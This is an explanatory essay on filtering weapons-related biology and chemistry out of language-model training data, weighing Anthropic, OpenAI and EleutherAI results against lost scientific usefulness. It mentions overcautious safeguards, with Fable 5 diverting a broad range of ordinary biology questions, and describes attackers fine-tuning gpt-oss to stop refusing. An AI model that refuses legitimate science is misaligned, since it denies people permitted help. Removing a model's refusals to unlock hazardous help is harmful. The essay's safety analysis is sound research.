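A developer who filters training data to keep a model from learning about a weapon has to decide how much related science to remove. A narrow filter removes only text that is plainly about weapons. The model keeps nearly all its useful science, but this includes the microbiology and chemistry on which the weapons depend. A broad filter removes much of that science too, so doctors, students and vaccine researchers lose a useful assistant. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse the right biology questions, describes the same choice in safeguards that operate while people use a model. Some developers have their models refuse whole categories of biology to be safe, while others allow more and may let dangerous details through.

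### Why reconstruction moves the boundary

If a model could learn only what its training text states, the developer could remove every document that states a hazardous fact and keep the rest. Reconstruction makes this harder. Let *D′* be the filtered corpus and cl(*D′*) be everything that a given model can infer from it. The filter keeps a hazardous fact *h* from the model only if

*h* ∉ cl(*D′*)

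Suppose the model can infer *h* from two harmless facts, *a* and *b*. Removing only *h* won't prevent this, so the developer must also remove *a* or *b*. If the model can infer *a* from two even more ordinary facts, removing *a* is not enough either. Each step removes more science that many people need. A more capable model can also infer more from the same data, so it may need a broader filter.

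However, the developer may need to remove only a few facts that a hazardous procedure requires and that can't be inferred from the rest of the corpus. This works only if there is no other way to do the steps that depend on those facts and the user can't look the facts up. Specialists would have to identify them, and the developer could hardly publish the list for others to check.

Broad filters also reduce the amount of training text. Mohri compared training on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, with training on five versions of the sample from which standard quality filters had removed between half and 98% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. Large models even improved when the training text included extra pages whose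 words were in random order.

A company with plenty of computing power may therefore lose some general ability with every harmless page it discards. The effect is probably small for now, because hazard filters remove far less text than these quality filters. Mohri also predicts that training on the full 240-trillion-token collection would overtake training on a filtered version only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 40 million times the compute used to train each *Deep Ignorance* model.

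### A one-third cut at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the clearest figures from a leading company. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on text from which a classifier had removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP benchmark questions from 33.7% to 30.8%.

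That is a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues describe it as a 33% reduction because they count from the 25% that blind guessing would score:

share of ability kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

So the filter removed a third of the measurable ability. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be roughly 28% to 39% if the two errors are independent.

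Neither model scored far above chance. Assuming a model guesses at random whenever it can't answer a question, the unfiltered model could answer about 116 of every 1,000 questions and the filtered one about 77, a drop of about a third. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% to 50% of the score above chance on its multiple-choice test, so the two results are closer than their reputations suggest, though the tests used different questions.

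Chen and colleagues tried several classifiers, from simple word matching to having Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify each document. They compared the classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small model and also tried adding Claude as a second stage. With the second stage, models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on the unfiltered data.

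They suspect the test documents caused the problem, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and they differ from real web pages. A good score on artificial documents is evidently a poor predictor of whether a filter will work.

They then chose a threshold at which the model showed no significant loss on their tests of science, mathematics, code and prose. Overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. They left it to later work to measure how much of the lost third an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or putting the missing information in the prompt.

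### Wei's account and O'Brien's reply

In early 2026, Jerry Wei explained on social media why Anthropic had decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only directly relevant text had fairly small effects, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the filters. But he expected an effective filter would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and he was not sure the lower risk would justify the loss to the life sciences. Anthropic also tried filtering another kind of data, apparently examples of models using tools to do research, and still did not get enough assurance against misuse.

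Wei gave no figures, so it is unclear whether his "small effects" include the one-third cut or come from later trials. In a forum discussion of his post, one commenter asked what had changed since Chen and colleagues' favourable report, and another suspected that Anthropic had simply turned to cheaper methods.

Kyle O'Brien, replying in a personal capacity, welcomed the account but thought it left out too much to settle anything. He asked how much harmless biology the models had lost along with the dangerous knowledge, and whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages. He also asked whether the tests used textbook questions or long tasks written by experts, and whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Cost need not have prevented Anthropic from running them, since another writer estimated that training a model about the size of those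 in *Deep Ignorance* costs around $20,000. O'Brien agreed that it will be hard to remove material precisely with crude filters.

He asked what Anthropic had used to replace the removed documents. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion tokens of biology and a broad filter removes 4 billion, most of them harmless. If the developer replaces them with ordinary web pages, the model trains on little more than 6 billion tokens of biology and learns less about the subject. The developer can keep the total at 10 billion by adding general biology instead, repeating some documents if necessary.

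O'Brien reports that this kind of replacement prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge in his project. Chen and colleagues drew their replacement text from a larger initial pool, which kept the total amount of text constant but not necessarily the amount of biology. The choice of replacement text may therefore explain some of the apparent loss of harmless knowledge under broad filters.

Replacing the filtered text with general biology also carries a risk, because a model would need general biology to reconstruct the missing knowledge. O'Brien does not mention this effect, but models with 6.9 billion parameters may be too weak to show it.

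### A public model and a fuller one

O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid much of the trade-off. The developer would pretrain one model on filtered text and then split it into two versions. The public version, which more than 99% of users would have, would go straight to ordinary fine-tuning and might know biology up to about the first year of a doctorate. The other version would train on the removed text before fine-tuning, and only registered users, such as professional biologists, could use it.

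The proposal assumes that a small group of scientists needs the restricted knowledge and that the danger comes mainly from the general public. It would not stop someone who registers under false pretences or steals the weights of the fuller version.

In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because offering one version with advanced virology and one without would take two full training runs, which it considers prohibitively expensive. But O'Brien's two versions would share the most expensive stage of training. Rathi and Radford likewise expect that a developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently, without starting again, though this would still be quite expensive for an attacker.

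That difference must arise because the developer has a larger budget and already has the removed text, since the training itself takes the same amount of computing whoever does it. An attacker who obtained the text would be at much less of a disadvantage, as with the protein models.

Knowledge localisation would need only one training run, but Anthropic has not used GRAM's removable modules in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. It also says that some dual-use abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor localisation could separate them cleanly.

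### What OpenAI found with half the biology

Outsiders can seldom tell how much a company filters. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly filter, but "who knows if they do it". She noted that OpenAI had hinted at filtering the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

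Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. To measure the effect, they compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but was trained without the cut. They first trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same examples as for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two models scored similarly.

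They conclude that filtering brought no "easy wins". They also think the result may have a benefit, because an attacker might gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology.

The comparison does not support Casper and colleagues' reading of it as a case in which filtering did not work, or their suggestion that implementation details may matter. The known difference between the two models' data was that some datasets were halved, and a model can learn a great deal from the remaining half. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, leaving in half of the specialised text undid most of a filter's effect. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini had also gone through the CBRN filters, and if it had, the comparison does not test those filters.

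Wallace and colleagues also tested how dangerous a skilled attacker with a multimillion-dollar computing budget could make gpt-oss. They trained it further on biology problems, letting it search the web as it worked. Its scores rose on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. Across four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well on average as o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, but in OpenAI's own tests it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Nobody gave an unfiltered version of gpt-oss the same training, so the results do not show how much the filter had limited its abilities.

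### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

A system card is a document in which a company describes a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has only a general sentence on filtering, in which the company says it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Anthropic does not explain there what the classification was for.

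One forum writer claims that Anthropic filtered some CBRN text out of Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below the ability level at which the company requires stricter safeguards. That level, part of what Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical education make or use CBRN weapons. The writer says that the filtering did not conclusively keep the model below this level, and that Anthropic later decided that doing the same for more capable models would remove too much biology and chemistry from the data.

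Anthropic's own documents confirm only part of this account. The company said that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists its measures against misuse as classifiers, later review of conversations, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users, and does not include pretraining filtering. The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic did not filter, because the list covers only protections for a deployed model.

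Opus 4's test results are consistent with a narrow filter but don't show that there was one. In a planning exercise, participants with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53, just under the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. But on 33 questions about dangerous knowledge, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. A narrow filter might produce a model that has improved at tasks but not at recalling hazardous facts. However, each group in the exercise had only eight to ten people, and Anthropic considers the grading of the 33 questions unreliable.

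The system cards of 2026 describe two levels of access, though not the system O'Brien proposed. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same arrangement. Because the configurations share a model, the public one presumably has the hazardous knowledge too, and the safeguards have to keep users from reaching it.

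For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic again mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods", some of which might target weapons information. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they filtered, and without that figure nobody outside the company can judge whether a filter was narrow, broad or absent.

Safeguards used instead of filtering can also be too broad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions causes Fable 5 users to be switched to an older model. A company can correct such mistakes by adjusting the classifier or exempting a laboratory from it, whereas correcting a filter's mistakes requires training the model further.

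A classifier protects only the conversations it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers were not running on chats with its contractors. Filtering the training data avoids this kind of failure because the gap it leaves in a model's knowledge doesn't depend on a classifier being switched on.

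### Why company reports look worse than the research

Filtering looks much more successful in the *Deep Ignorance* models than in Wei's account. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because published experiments have mostly found that filtering has a larger effect in larger models. But companies' models are far larger than any in those experiments, so if the trend reverses at some size, the companies would see it first.

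Differences between the filters probably matter more. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list removed many harmless documents, and extra general biology data made up for most of the damage. Wei might well call that filter broad. Chen and colleagues chose a setting that did no significant harm to science performance. But better filters alone might not have satisfied Anthropic, because Anthropic tests for something different.

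O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether models could recall facts. Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 included long virology tasks, and it gave the model search and research tools even for the tests of knowledge. If a model can look up the answer, a filter could work as intended and hardly change the result.

Researchers and companies also judge success differently. Researchers compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one and count any large gap as a success. A company wants to know whether the model is still below a fixed level of danger. Suppose that level is 50 and the unfiltered model would score 90. A filter that cuts the score by a third brings it down to 60, which is a clear effect but still too high. If the next model would score 120 without a filter, the same cut leaves it at 80. The company then needs its classifiers anyway, and the filter has also removed some of the model's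 scientific knowledge.

Tool use and this higher bar could account for much of the disagreement without either side being wrong about its own models. They also suggest why a company might drop a filter that works. As a rough model, the risk from misuse is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, multiplied by how much the model then helps. Suppose that classifiers stop nine attempts in ten and that a filter reduces the model's help by a third:

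| Protection | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Filter only | 67% |
| Classifiers only | 10% |
| Both | 6.7% |

With classifiers in place, the filter lowers the risk by only 3.3 percentage points, and a company may decide that this doesn't justify making the assistant worse for biologists. But those 3.3 points are a third of the risk that remains with classifiers alone, and that reduction could matter a good deal for a danger as serious as a biological weapon. Only the first two rows of the table apply to an open-weight model, because its users can turn the classifiers off.
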